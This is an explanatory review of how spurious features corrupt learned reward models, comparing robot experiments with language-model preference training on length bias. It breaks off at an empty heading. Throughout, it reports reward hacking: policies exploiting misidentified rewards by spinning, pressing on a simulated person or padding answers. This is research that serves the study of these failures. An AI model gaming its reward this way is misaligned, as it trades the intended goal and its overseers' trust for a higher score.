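# Do findings about spurious features in robot reward learning carry over to language model preference training?

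## Learning a reward from comparisons, and how a spurious feature gets in

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine to do things that nobody can specify with a formula. People compare two behaviours, or two pieces of text, and mark the better one; each such judgement is a preference comparison. A neural network called the reward model learns from many of these comparisons to score new behaviours or responses. A second system, the policy, learns to act or write in ways that raise the score. The method is used for both robot arms and chatbots.

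The intended reward is what the designer wants the reward model to measure. The model may learn something different because the comparisons also contain spurious features, which are properties that predict the labels in the training data even though the intended reward does not depend on them. Under reward models that learned such features, simulated robot arms have learned to spin in place and language models have learned to write at length. Robot experiments are often easier to interpret, since in a simulator the experimenter can write down the true reward and measure how far the learned one departs from it, so people who study language models like to cite them. Whether the robot findings support the claims made about text depends on what goes wrong in each case.

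Robot reward learning and language model preference training share an origin. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's modern form to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. A 2019 paper applied the method to language models and established much of the vocabulary used today.

### From comparisons to a policy

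The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
```

Here r is the score. The probability that A is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% if A and B score the same, about 73% if A leads by 1, and about 95% if A leads by 3. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use this formula for simulated robots, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the same formula for text. For a robot, r(A) is a sum over all the steps of a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run. For a language model,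 it is a single number for one response to one prompt.

The labels don't give scores directly, so different reward functions can fit them equally well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the data can identify only differences between responses to the same prompt. In robot reward learning, comparisons of whole runs also constrain the total rewards but not how the network divides them among the steps.

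Reinforcement learning then takes over. The policy produces behaviour, the reward model scores it, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models the usual objective also contains a KL penalty:

```
maximize:  average score  −  β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)
```

The reference policy is the model before reward training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty limits how far a mistaken score can shift the policy, but it doesn't correct the score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's probability as an implicit reward, so a spurious feature can enter there as well.

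Results about behavioural cloning need separate handling because it is a different procedure. The network learns to predict a demonstrator's actions from the situations in which they were taken, without using a score. Cloned policies also suffer from causal confusion, which means treating a correlate of the right action (or of a preference) as its cause. But a cloned policy that relies on a misleading cue only acts wrongly when the cue misleads. When a reward model relies on such a cue, the cue raises the score, so training pushes the policy to produce more of it, possibly far more than any labeller saw.

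*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" only for causal confusion that arises while learning the reward. It also describes a related fault, goal misgeneralization, in which the policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin. Language models go through both cloning and reward training. Lambert describes instruction fine-tuning, which comes before reward training, as imitation of preselected examples, so findings about robots trained by cloning bear more directly on instruction fine-tuning than on the reward model.

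### One formula, two settings

| | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two trajectories | Two responses to a prompt |
| What the reward model receives | Positions, speeds, forces or camera images | Text |
| Scoring | Step by step, then summed | Usually once, for the whole response |
| Effect of an action | Changes the physical state, and with it the next choice | Usually none: the next prompt comes from a dataset |
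| Where the policy starts | Often from random weights | From a pretrained model, which also serves as reference policy |

The row about the effect of an action probably matters most, because small changes add up over many steps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward includes the cost of the insulin. At any one moment it behaves almost like the original controller, leaning slightly towards smaller doses, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A language model that answers once and stops has no later states to drift into, although its answer can still be unlike anything in the comparisons.

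The contrast between the two settings is weaker than it was. *CLIFT* (2026) trains a reward model for humanoid robots on top of a pretrained vision-language model. Another vision-language model proposes candidate reward sequences, human comparisons select among them, and the selected sequences become the training targets. Laidlaw and colleagues expected that treating language models as single-step would no longer be accurate once the models acted over many turns or used tools, which they now do. The table therefore describes the experiments behind most of the evidence better than it describes the newest systems.

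### Three ways for a feature to be wrong

"Spurious" covers faults with different origins, and much of the confusion about transfer comes from running them together.

A distractor does not affect the labels but is correlated with something that does. In Tien and colleagues' causal diagram, some features influence the reward, while nuisance features are only correlated with them, either through a shared cause or through the way someone collected the data. The true reward in their reaching task depends on the distance to the target and the effort spent, so joint speed is a distractor. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a person teaching a robot arm to fetch a box big enough for toys always sees a large red box beside a small blue one and always chooses the large one. A reward model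 can fit every label using colour alone, so when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red box, it may score the small red box higher.

An unwanted influence does affect the labeller's choices, although the designer does not want it to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that gives weight to length or confidence then matches the labellers' preferences correctly, so the problem is in the labels.

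A reward model can also learn a relevant feature in the wrong form. In the robot feeding task of Tien and colleagues, the distance from spoon to mouth matters, and nearly all the training runs approach the mouth from the front. The reward model learned the signed difference in position instead of the distance. The two agree as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. Past the mouth, the signed difference keeps improving, so the score is highest somewhere behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs cannot fix this, because the input is relevant.

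The same fault could occur with text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that the best level of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing. A reward model trained mostly on answers that were too long could learn that shorter is always better, and would then overrate very short answers.

The labels fit real features poorly, and length is an example. Longer responses tend to be more complete, length impresses some readers, and up to a point it is useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if, for a given prompt and with the other measured features held fixed, the expected true reward does not depend on it. This definition is relative to a stated distribution of prompts and responses, and the paper concedes that length may count as relevant under it, since length takes part in several mechanisms at once. The term "length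 bias" therefore doesn't specify which fault a language model has.

### Two features that never come apart

A small calculation shows how a distractor gains weight. Let the intended reward be x, and let the reward model see two features, x and z, to which it gives the weights u and v:

```
r = u·x + v·z
```

Suppose that in every training pair, the difference in z between the two responses equals the difference in x. The difference in score is then (u + v) times the difference in x. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in score, so the data can determine only the sum u + v. If the labels follow the intended reward, with the noise the formula assumes, that sum is 1. The correct weights (1, 0) then fit the data no better than (0, 1), (2, −1), or any other weights that add up to 1.

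The data do not determine which of these weights are learned, so a tie-breaker is needed. A common one is to prefer small weights. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 and 0.5, with a sum of 0.5, compared with 1 for the correct weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Tien and colleagues used in fitting their networks, favors this kind of solution, though a deep network will not follow the arithmetic exactly.

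Suppose the policy finds an action that lowers x by 1 and raises z by 3. Its true value is −1, but the reward model gives it 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = +1. The weights (2, −1), which fit the same data equally well, would have given it −5. No test on held-out pairs from the same source could have revealed this error, because the reward model agrees exactly with the intended reward on all such pairs. More pairs of that kind would not help either, but pairs in which z varies while x stays fixed would.

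A reward with only two weights resembles a language model's reward model more than it seems to. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) analyses reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, and notes that removing the last layer of a pretrained language model gives such features. The weights are then those of the last layer.

Real correlations are rarely perfect, and the sources differ on how much more data can help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that perfectly correlated factors cannot be disentangled and that strongly correlated ones require large amounts of data. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Selective Tie Learning*. They build on an earlier analysis of DPO by an overlapping team, which found that a spurious feature gains weight either because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because differences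 in it correlate with differences in a relevant feature, which gives it some of that feature's predictive power. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs are drawn from, so a larger sample changes neither. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds that removing the average difference does not remove the effect of the correlation.

The pessimistic result assumes a simplified, log-linear policy. In ordinary statistics, a model that has the right form and receives every cause of the label as an input should eventually give an imperfectly correlated distractor zero weight. Reward models seldom meet those conditions, so the pessimistic result is probably closer to the truth in practice. But it also assumes that preferences depend only on the relevant features, so it doesn't cover a labeller who really does like long answers.

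### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

When a robot finding carries over to language models, the failure pattern, its cause, or its remedy may be the same. In the failure pattern, which Tien and colleagues call reward misidentification, the reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, but optimizing it produces behaviour that is poor by the intended reward. The cause is whatever put the spurious correlation into the data and led the reward model to use it.

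The two-feature example shows why the first can hold without the others. Suppose z sways the labellers, so that they choose as if the reward were 0.5x + 0.5z. The reward model again learns weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and gives +1 to an action worth −1. From the outside, this looks identical to the distractor case. But if we collect new pairs in which x and z vary independently, the distractor's weight falls to zero, while the unwanted influence keeps its weight of 0.5, now estimated more precisely. This experiment is hard to run on text, where it is often unclear whether such pairs exist or can be written.

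A remedy can also carry over when the cause of the problem does not. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of a policy that stays close, in a particular sense, to the one it started from. The bound requires the learned or hand-written reward to correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, but it doesn't depend on why the two differ elsewhere.

Citations in the language model literature seldom separate these levels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite the robot study as evidence that optimism about simple reward models may be misplaced. That is a claim about the failure pattern, and a fair use of the study. Lamparth and colleagues cite it, among several works, for the point that comparisons underdetermine the reward, which follows from the Bradley-Terry formula and doesn't depend on the robot experiments. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites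 it for the learning dynamics that make reward models rely on brittle features. The study supports this only weakly, because Tien and colleagues mainly compared finished reward models under different inputs, labels and network sizes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) cites the study for "reward confusion" and, unlike the others, also plants a spurious rule in a text task of its own.

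Robot reward learning also borrows from language model research. Hwang and colleagues cite a study of over-optimization in language models to support a general statement about optimizing flawed rewards.

A direct test would run the same experiment on a robot and a language model, with the same planted feature, kind of labels and measurements. No such test seems to have been published. Laidlaw and colleagues come closest, applying one definition of reward hacking and one remedy to traffic control with autonomous cars, a pandemic simulator, the insulin controller, a toy gridworld and a language model. Outside the language model, however, the faulty rewards are written by hand, such as average speed in place of commuting time, and nobody planted a spurious feature. Moya and colleagues do plant one, in synthetic data, a small neural network and a language model that recommends hotels, but not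 in a robot. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from a pretrained simulated walker to imitate language model fine-tuning, and uses it to compare training objectives.

The methods for such an experiment already exist. Hwang and colleagues tie colour to size in a simulated manipulation task and swap the colours at test time. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) adds irrelevant cues, such as a year in the answer, to either 10% or 90% of the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrites responses to increase one property, such as padding, while the rest of the content stays the same. Until someone combines a robot experiment with a matching language model experiment, the case for transfer has to be made one mechanism at a time, using experiments that differ in more than the domain.

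## Robot experiments: accurate reward models that train bad behaviour

Most of the robot evidence comes from simulated experiments by Tien and colleagues, which centre on three tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a seated person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, the robot rubs a tool against a spot on the person's arm. The reward model receives a list of named numbers (13 in Reacher, 40 in Feeding and 42 in Itch Scratching) and no camera images. The team sorted these inputs into causal inputs, which the true reward depends on, and distractors. Reacher has 5 causal inputs (the offset from fingertip to target and the torques at the two joints) and 8 distractors, such as the angles and speeds of the joints.

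The team trained an expert policy on the true reward, then generated runs at six noise levels, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They used the true reward, with no human labels, to decide every comparison. The largest dataset has 52,326 comparisons, but they come from pairing only 324 runs with each other. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and about 10,000 to 14,000 weights in total. The team then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, with three random seeds.

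| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the reward model | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned score of the two policies, in the same order | 45.0 / 3.4 | 277.2 / 124.0 | 16.6 / 10.3 |
| True reward of the two policies, in the same order | −42.7 / −5.6 | −27.4 / 128.9 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

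The two caregiving tasks come from the simulator Assistive Gym. A feeding run succeeds there if at least 75% of the food reaches the mouth, and a scratching run succeeds if the tool makes at least 25 scratching motions near the itch (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020, *Assistive VR Gym*).

A policy can turn out badly because the reward was wrong, or because reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that scores well. The learned scores rule out the second explanation here, because in all three tasks the reward model scores the bad policy above the good one. Better optimization of that reward would not have favoured the good policy.

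The test accuracies are less impressive than they look. If the runs divide evenly among the six noise levels, about 84% of the pairs compare runs with different amounts of noise. If more noise also always made a run worse, a reward model that recognised only how random the movements were, and guessed on the remaining pairs, would get about 92% right. The reward model for Itch Scratching got 92.8%. This doesn't show that it was detecting randomness, but test accuracy could hardly distinguish a model that did so from one that had learned the task.

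More data helped a lot only in Feeding, where going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603. The same increase raised it only from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher and from 0 to 0.013 in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 while the reward model's test accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966. The appendix adds Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land gently. The reward model trained on the largest dataset reached a test accuracy of 0.943, but the resulting policy earned a true reward of −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward.

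### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

To see what a reward model had learned, the team computed gradient saliency maps, which show how steeply the score changes with each input at each moment of a run. They also recorded how widely each input varied during the run. Both measurements are needed to explain the spinning arm in Reacher. The score rose only slightly with the speed of one joint, but the policy could make that joint move fast enough to earn a large score. The reward model also gave a higher score when part of the fingertip's offset grew, when it should have given a lower one.

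The test pairs did not reveal this. Some training runs ended with the arm folded up far from the target, and the reward model correctly ranked them below the runs that reached it. The bad policy also folds the arm, but then spins it, presumably faster than in nearly all the training runs.

In Feeding, the reward model learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The saliency map shows this error, because the slope for that input stays nearly constant throughout the run when it should change sign as the spoon passes the mouth. The training data contained many more low-reward states on one side of the face than on the other, so it did little to teach the network this change of sign. The policy still fed the person in 60% of runs, but its average true reward was negative, so the success rate understates the damage.

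In Itch Scratching, the reward model had both kinds of fault. It used a signed difference in place of a distance and gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool close to the itch.

In the first version of the paper, Tien and colleagues used mostly linear reward models and 2,000 comparisons. In the two caregiving tasks, every successful run applied some force to the person, because the spoon has to touch the mouth and the scratching tool has to touch the arm. Most failed runs applied none. The linear models therefore gave force a large positive weight, although the true reward penalizes large forces. The feeding robot learned to press on the person's head, and the scratching robot learned to press its tool against its own base.

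### Changing one factor at a time

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the network. They measured each policy's success and estimated how far it had moved from the data used to train its reward model. To do this, they trained a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs in the training data from pairs the policy produced, then converted its output into an estimate of KL divergence. The estimate is larger when the two sets are easier to tell apart.

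**Distractors.** Removing all the distractors from Reacher improved performance greatly, and adding them back worsened it almost in proportion to their number. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence against them. In Feeding, removing the distractors brought no gain. The paper attributes this to the signed-difference error, which lies in a causal input and so isn't fixed by removing distractors. Consistent with this, removing the distractors lowered the estimated shift from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. The removal may also have taken away something relevant in Feeding, because the paper lists the spoon's current position as a distractor even though its own formula for the true reward includes that position.

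**Capacity.** The first version of the paper reported that larger reward models generally trained worse policies when some inputs were irrelevant, and warned that reward hacking would probably increase as models grow. The final version's results are more mixed. With the largest dataset, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, while performance on Reacher improved and then fell below its level with the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks did worse. The final abstract lists distractors, noisy labels and hidden inputs, but not capacity, as factors that worsen misidentification.

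**Label noise.** The team simulated four kinds of labelling error. The appendix gives the most detail on a "stochastic" labeller, who sometimes picks the worse run by chance. This labeller got fewer than 3% of the comparisons wrong. Adding more comparisons left that share about the same but appeared to make the policy worse. In Feeding, noisy labels did much more harm when distractors were present, raising the estimated shift from 4.7 to 13.2, compared with 7.0 to 8.0 without distractors. This may be because irrelevant inputs give the network more ways to fit wrong labels.

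When the reward model for Feeding could not observe a causal input, how much food was in the mouth or on the floor, success fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it didn't keep the food on the spoon. The estimated shift rose from 4.7 to 45.7, the largest increase for any factor in this task. The 0.973 for the fully informed reward model is hard to reconcile with the 0.603 in the main table, and the paper does not explain the difference, but the drop to 0.040 is large from either figure.

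The reward model for Itch Scratching failed to learn a complicated causal rule. A scratch counts only if the tool touches near the target, far enough from the previous contact, and without too much force. The model received all the numbers needed to work this out, including the tool's previous position and force. Performance improved drastically once the team added a single input, "scratched", which signals that a valid scratch has just happened. The paper suggests that the network may have settled on simple correlations that hold throughout a run, and so never learned a relation among many variables that matter only in certain situations. The saliency map supports this explanation, since the slopes stay almost constant over the run. The rule may also have been hard for a small network to learn from so few runs, even without those correlations.

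### How far the learned reward is from the true one

Training a policy is an expensive way of checking a reward model, and it mixes errors in the reward with failures of reinforcement learning. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a direct measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has two steps. The first removes potential shaping, which means bonuses that a policy receives on entering a state and pays back on leaving it. These bonuses cancel out over a run, except for an amount set by the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over some chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

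```
D = sqrt((1 − ρ) / 2)
```

A distance of 0 means the two rewards agree up to shaping and scale, and 1 means they are exact opposites. Two uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.707, so a distance of 0.7 means the rewards are almost uncorrelated.

Tien and colleagues measured each reward model's distance from the true reward twice, once on the states in its training data and once on the states that arose during policy training. The table gives the implied correlation in brackets.

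| Reward model | Training data | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Feeding, correct labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Feeding, stochastic labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Feeding, all causal inputs | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Feeding, food counts hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

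The comparison of network sizes is the clearest example. The larger network is slightly closer to the true reward on the training data, but in the states the policy visits, its scores are uncorrelated with the true reward, while the smaller network's scores are still weakly correlated. Anyone choosing between the two using held-out data from the original source would therefore have picked the larger network, which is the worse one for training the policy.

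The label-noise results show a reversal in the same direction, but it is so small that it's hard to interpret. The reward model that trained a poor policy also had a correlation of 0.95 on the policy's own states, which seems high. Reinforcement learning trains the policy towards the highest scores, so errors on a small share of transitions can greatly affect its behaviour while barely changing an average over all transitions.

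The hidden-input case is different because the error is already obvious on the training data. A reward model can rank whole runs well and still score badly on EPIC, because EPIC compares rewards for single transitions and the labels constrain only the total reward of a run. But computing the EPIC distance requires the true reward, which designers usually don't know if they need to learn a reward model.

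Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much true reward is lost by optimizing the learned reward instead. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance between the two rewards times a factor K. Roughly, K is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy makes some transition and how often that transition appears in the data used to measure the distance. If the distance is measured on the training data and the spinning arm makes transitions that almost never appear there, K is huge and the guarantee is worthless. The theorem is therefore consistent with everything in the table, because it is useful only if the measurement covers the states that optimization will reach.

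Later work has questioned EPIC as a measure. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which EPIC's first author co-wrote, shows that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as the paper defines it. The large gaps in the table probably hold despite these objections, but the difference between 0.13 and 0.16 may not.

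### Results that complicate the lesson

In a few of the experiments by Tien and colleagues, preference learning does not simply pick up spurious features and fail.

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. With the smallest dataset, it showed the usual pattern, in which the reward model did well on held-out pairs but scored the bad policy above the good one. With the largest dataset, the reward model scored the good policy far higher, 816 against 191, but the new policy still reached a success rate of only 0.330, against 0.860. The paper attributes this failure to reinforcement learning and says more careful tuning would probably have fixed it. The reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. So distractors don't always mislead the reward model, at least when the true reward is simple and the data are plentiful.

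McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a different problem in HalfCheetah. They collected new simulated comparisons throughout training, then froze the finished reward model and used it to train a second policy from random weights. The longer the original policy had trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it became and the worse the second policy did. With long training, nearly all the comparisons involved good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned little about how to get from bad running to good. The effect did not appear clearly in their small tabular environment. Still, the HalfCheetah result shows that good behaviour by the policy trained alongside a reward model is weak evidence that the reward model is right.

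Since bad policies moved far from the training data, Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing that movement. They estimated the KL divergence from the training data with a classifier, trained in advance and then frozen, and subtracted this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy could now exploit errors in the classifier as well as in the reward model. This result may not carry over to language models, because their KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy rather than from a dataset, and it needs no learned classifier since both models' probabilities are known.

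The team also tried a version of the obvious repair, which is to collect new comparisons once the policy has started to misbehave. They took 10 runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the old runs, updated the reward model and the policy, and repeated the cycle 50 times. Test error stayed very low, and the policy stayed bad. This is surprising, because the new comparisons should have covered exactly the behaviour the reward model was overrating. However, the trial was preliminary, and each round only fine-tuned the existing reward model and policy, which may have kept both close to where they started. The result is evidence against new comparisons reliably fixing the problem, but we can't infer much from it about how well a more careful version would work.

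The paper's account of the role of training data also changed between versions. The first version compared runs from a noisy expert with runs saved at different stages of an expert's training, and found that the noisy expert did as well or better. It also included 20 runs that a person steered by hand, some deliberately bad. These gave good results with fewer runs, but adding irrelevant inputs still hurt. It concluded that the way the runs were generated did not cause the problem. The workshop version, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), has a commented-out clause in the source of its abstract: "but not as sensitive to the type of training data". The final paper instead stresses data coverage.

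The two positions are compatible. Neither a noisy expert nor a half-trained one is likely to hold a spoon behind someone's head, so switching between them doesn't add the missing examples to the data. The early result therefore shows only that these particular ways of generating data were about equally good.

### Grid worlds and coloured cubes

Robot simulators are slow, and their spurious features arise by accident. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti) therefore introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark in which an agent moves around a small grid and the experimenters choose the misleading cue. The benchmark has six tasks and three kinds of spurious information.

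Three of the tasks add an irrelevant observation. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In these tasks, the agent has to cross an empty grid (Empty), avoid obstacles that appear at random (Dynamic Obstacles), or find a gap in a row of lava (Lava). In two other tasks, the spurious feature is position. The goal cell in Lava-Position and the correct door in Go to Door are usually in the same place during training but can be elsewhere in testing. In the last task, Fetch, the spurious feature is colour. The agent has to pick up a key, and most keys in training are yellow while most other objects are not.

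The training data imitate a setting in which serious failures are costly, so low-return runs make up at most 10% of them. The simpler tasks provide 300 comparisons and the two harder ones (Go to Door and Lava-Position) 600. Standard preference learning gave these returns over five runs:

| Task | Misleading cue | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Ripples in the glass | 12.90 | 8.20 |
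| Dynamic Obstacles | Ripples in the glass | 7.17 | 6.56 |
| Lava | Ripples in the glass | 8.70 | 12.83 |
| Lava-Position | Position of the goal | 3.51 | 1.26 |
| Go to Door | Position of the door | 1.58 | 0.31 |
| Fetch | Colour of the key | 10.60 | 2.85 |

In Lava the standard deviation is larger than the average, because some runs learned the right goal and others learned to reward the spurious one. In a separate test, the standard method failed in 6 of 25 runs. Chen and colleagues regard the frequency of such failures as the main difference between methods, including their own active-learning method, IMPEC. As in the two-feature calculation, the data did not determine the weights, and here the random seed seems to have done so, which means a team that trained one reward model and got a good policy could have been lucky.

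More data helped here, presumably because the extra runs include more cases in which the agent stops somewhere other than the goal. The standard method still failed at times with 900 comparisons, six times as many as IMPEC's initial set, but with 1,500 its results became about as stable as IMPEC's. Go to Door is weaker evidence about spurious features than the other tasks, since every method did badly on it.

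Hwang and colleagues ran a harsher test with red and blue cubes, because colour and size were perfectly correlated in training. The robot arm should always handle the larger cube. In the picking task, a plain reward model's accuracy fell from 0.980 to 0.540 when the colours were swapped, which is close to guessing. In the pushing task, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.987. The training labels fit colour as well as size in both tasks, so the difference must come from the network and from how each task presents the two features.

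With camera images in place of named numbers, accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.167 in the picking task and from 1.000 to 0.053 in a pulling task. Accuracy that far below one half means that the reward model was following colour almost every time. Colour is easier to read from an image than size. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons of the same kind per task brought only marginal gains for a plain reward model trained on two tasks at once. The contrast with the grid world makes sense, because the larger dataset there could include exceptions to the correlation, and here it could not.

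### What simulation leaves untested

All of these failures are measured against policies trained on the true reward, but that benchmark holds only inside the simulator. Erickson and colleagues had eight people interact in virtual reality with simulated caregiving robots, whose policies were trained on the simulator's own rewards. One robot's success rate fell from 48% with simulated people to 0% with real people at scratching, and from 32% to 0% at drinking. Another robot's success rate at feeding rose from 77% to 100%. The main problem was that the simulated people had fixed heights and did not bend at the waist. The study used no reward model, so a policy trained on a learned reward might also fail with real people because the simulated people were unrealistic, rather than because of a spurious feature.

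Existing experiments with people and physical robots address other questions. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants compared pairs of robot trajectories, and the researchers ran the learned rewards on real robots. For a tabletop task, the median correlation with the intended reward was 0.97. But the instructions to participants specified that reward, so the study measures how well the method recovers a stated goal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests a misleading cue on a real robot that pulls a book from a shelf either sideways or upwards. In the training data, each movement appears more often with one background colour. But this robot learned by behavioural cloning, which copies demonstrations without a reward model, so the experiment doesn't test reward learning.

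The reward models in the main experiments were also tiny and started from random weights. Most took as input a few dozen numbers that someone had already chosen and named, so a person could read the list and remove the joint speeds. The results don't show how a large pretrained network would behave if trained on the same comparisons, or whether anyone could make such a list for a paragraph of text.

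The largest gap concerns the labels. In the three main tasks, in Lunar Lander and in the coloured-cube tests, a known reward or a fixed rule produced every label, and the errors that Tien and colleagues added in their noise tests came from simulated labellers. These experiments can therefore show how a reward model picks up a distractor or learns a relevant feature in the wrong form, but not what happens when the labeller is swayed by something that shouldn't count, as a reader might be by the length of an answer.

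## Language model experiments: length, agreement and style

In text experiments, by contrast, many of the labels come from people, but nobody can write down the true reward for an answer to an open question. Researchers therefore usually pick a property that should not matter much, such as length, and measure how much the reward model's scores depend on it.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of this kind. Earlier researchers had noticed that language models write longer answers after reward training, but had largely dismissed this as an artifact of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement from this training was simply length. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets with different kinds of labels. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the label favors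 whichever of two answers to a technical question has more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair and was instructed to be unhelpful in one of them, which was then labeled worse without anyone judging the text.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
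| Average length before and after reward training, in tokens | 100 / 230 | 59 / 94 | 203 / 257 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 27.2% | 53.4% |
| Win rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| Win rate, policy trained on length alone | 56% | 64% | 59% |

The win rate is how often simulated annotators (a set of prompted OpenAI models) chose the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's.

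To measure the share of the gain not due to length, the team sorted both policies' answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each band. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The resulting share of 2.0% is uncertain because few bands on WebGPT or Stack contained many answers from both policies. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer on WebGPT, the share was 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack, so length still accounts for most of the gain on the first two. The share may be higher on Stack partly because the starting policy's answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

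### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward and trained on a formula that contains nothing but length:

```
reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |
```

The token-counting reward had a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack, and training kept the usual KL penalty. Its results were within two points of the learned reward's on every dataset. At least by this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons had no clear advantage over counting tokens.

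The simulated annotators may also favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policy wrote longer answers (167 tokens) and had a lower win rate (53%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy lengthens its answers by describing more. If so, length is a much more useful feature than joint speed was in the robot experiments, since rewarding a robot arm for joint speed alone would be unlikely to bring its fingertip to the target.

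Changes to the reinforcement learning step shortened the answers, but they remained longer than before that step. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and annotators still preferred these answers to the standard policy's 49% of the time. About 100 tokens per answer had therefore increased the reward without making annotators more likely to choose the answer. A direct penalty on length made training fail on two of the three datasets. The team concluded that the length bias came mainly from the reward model.

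### Balancing the lengths

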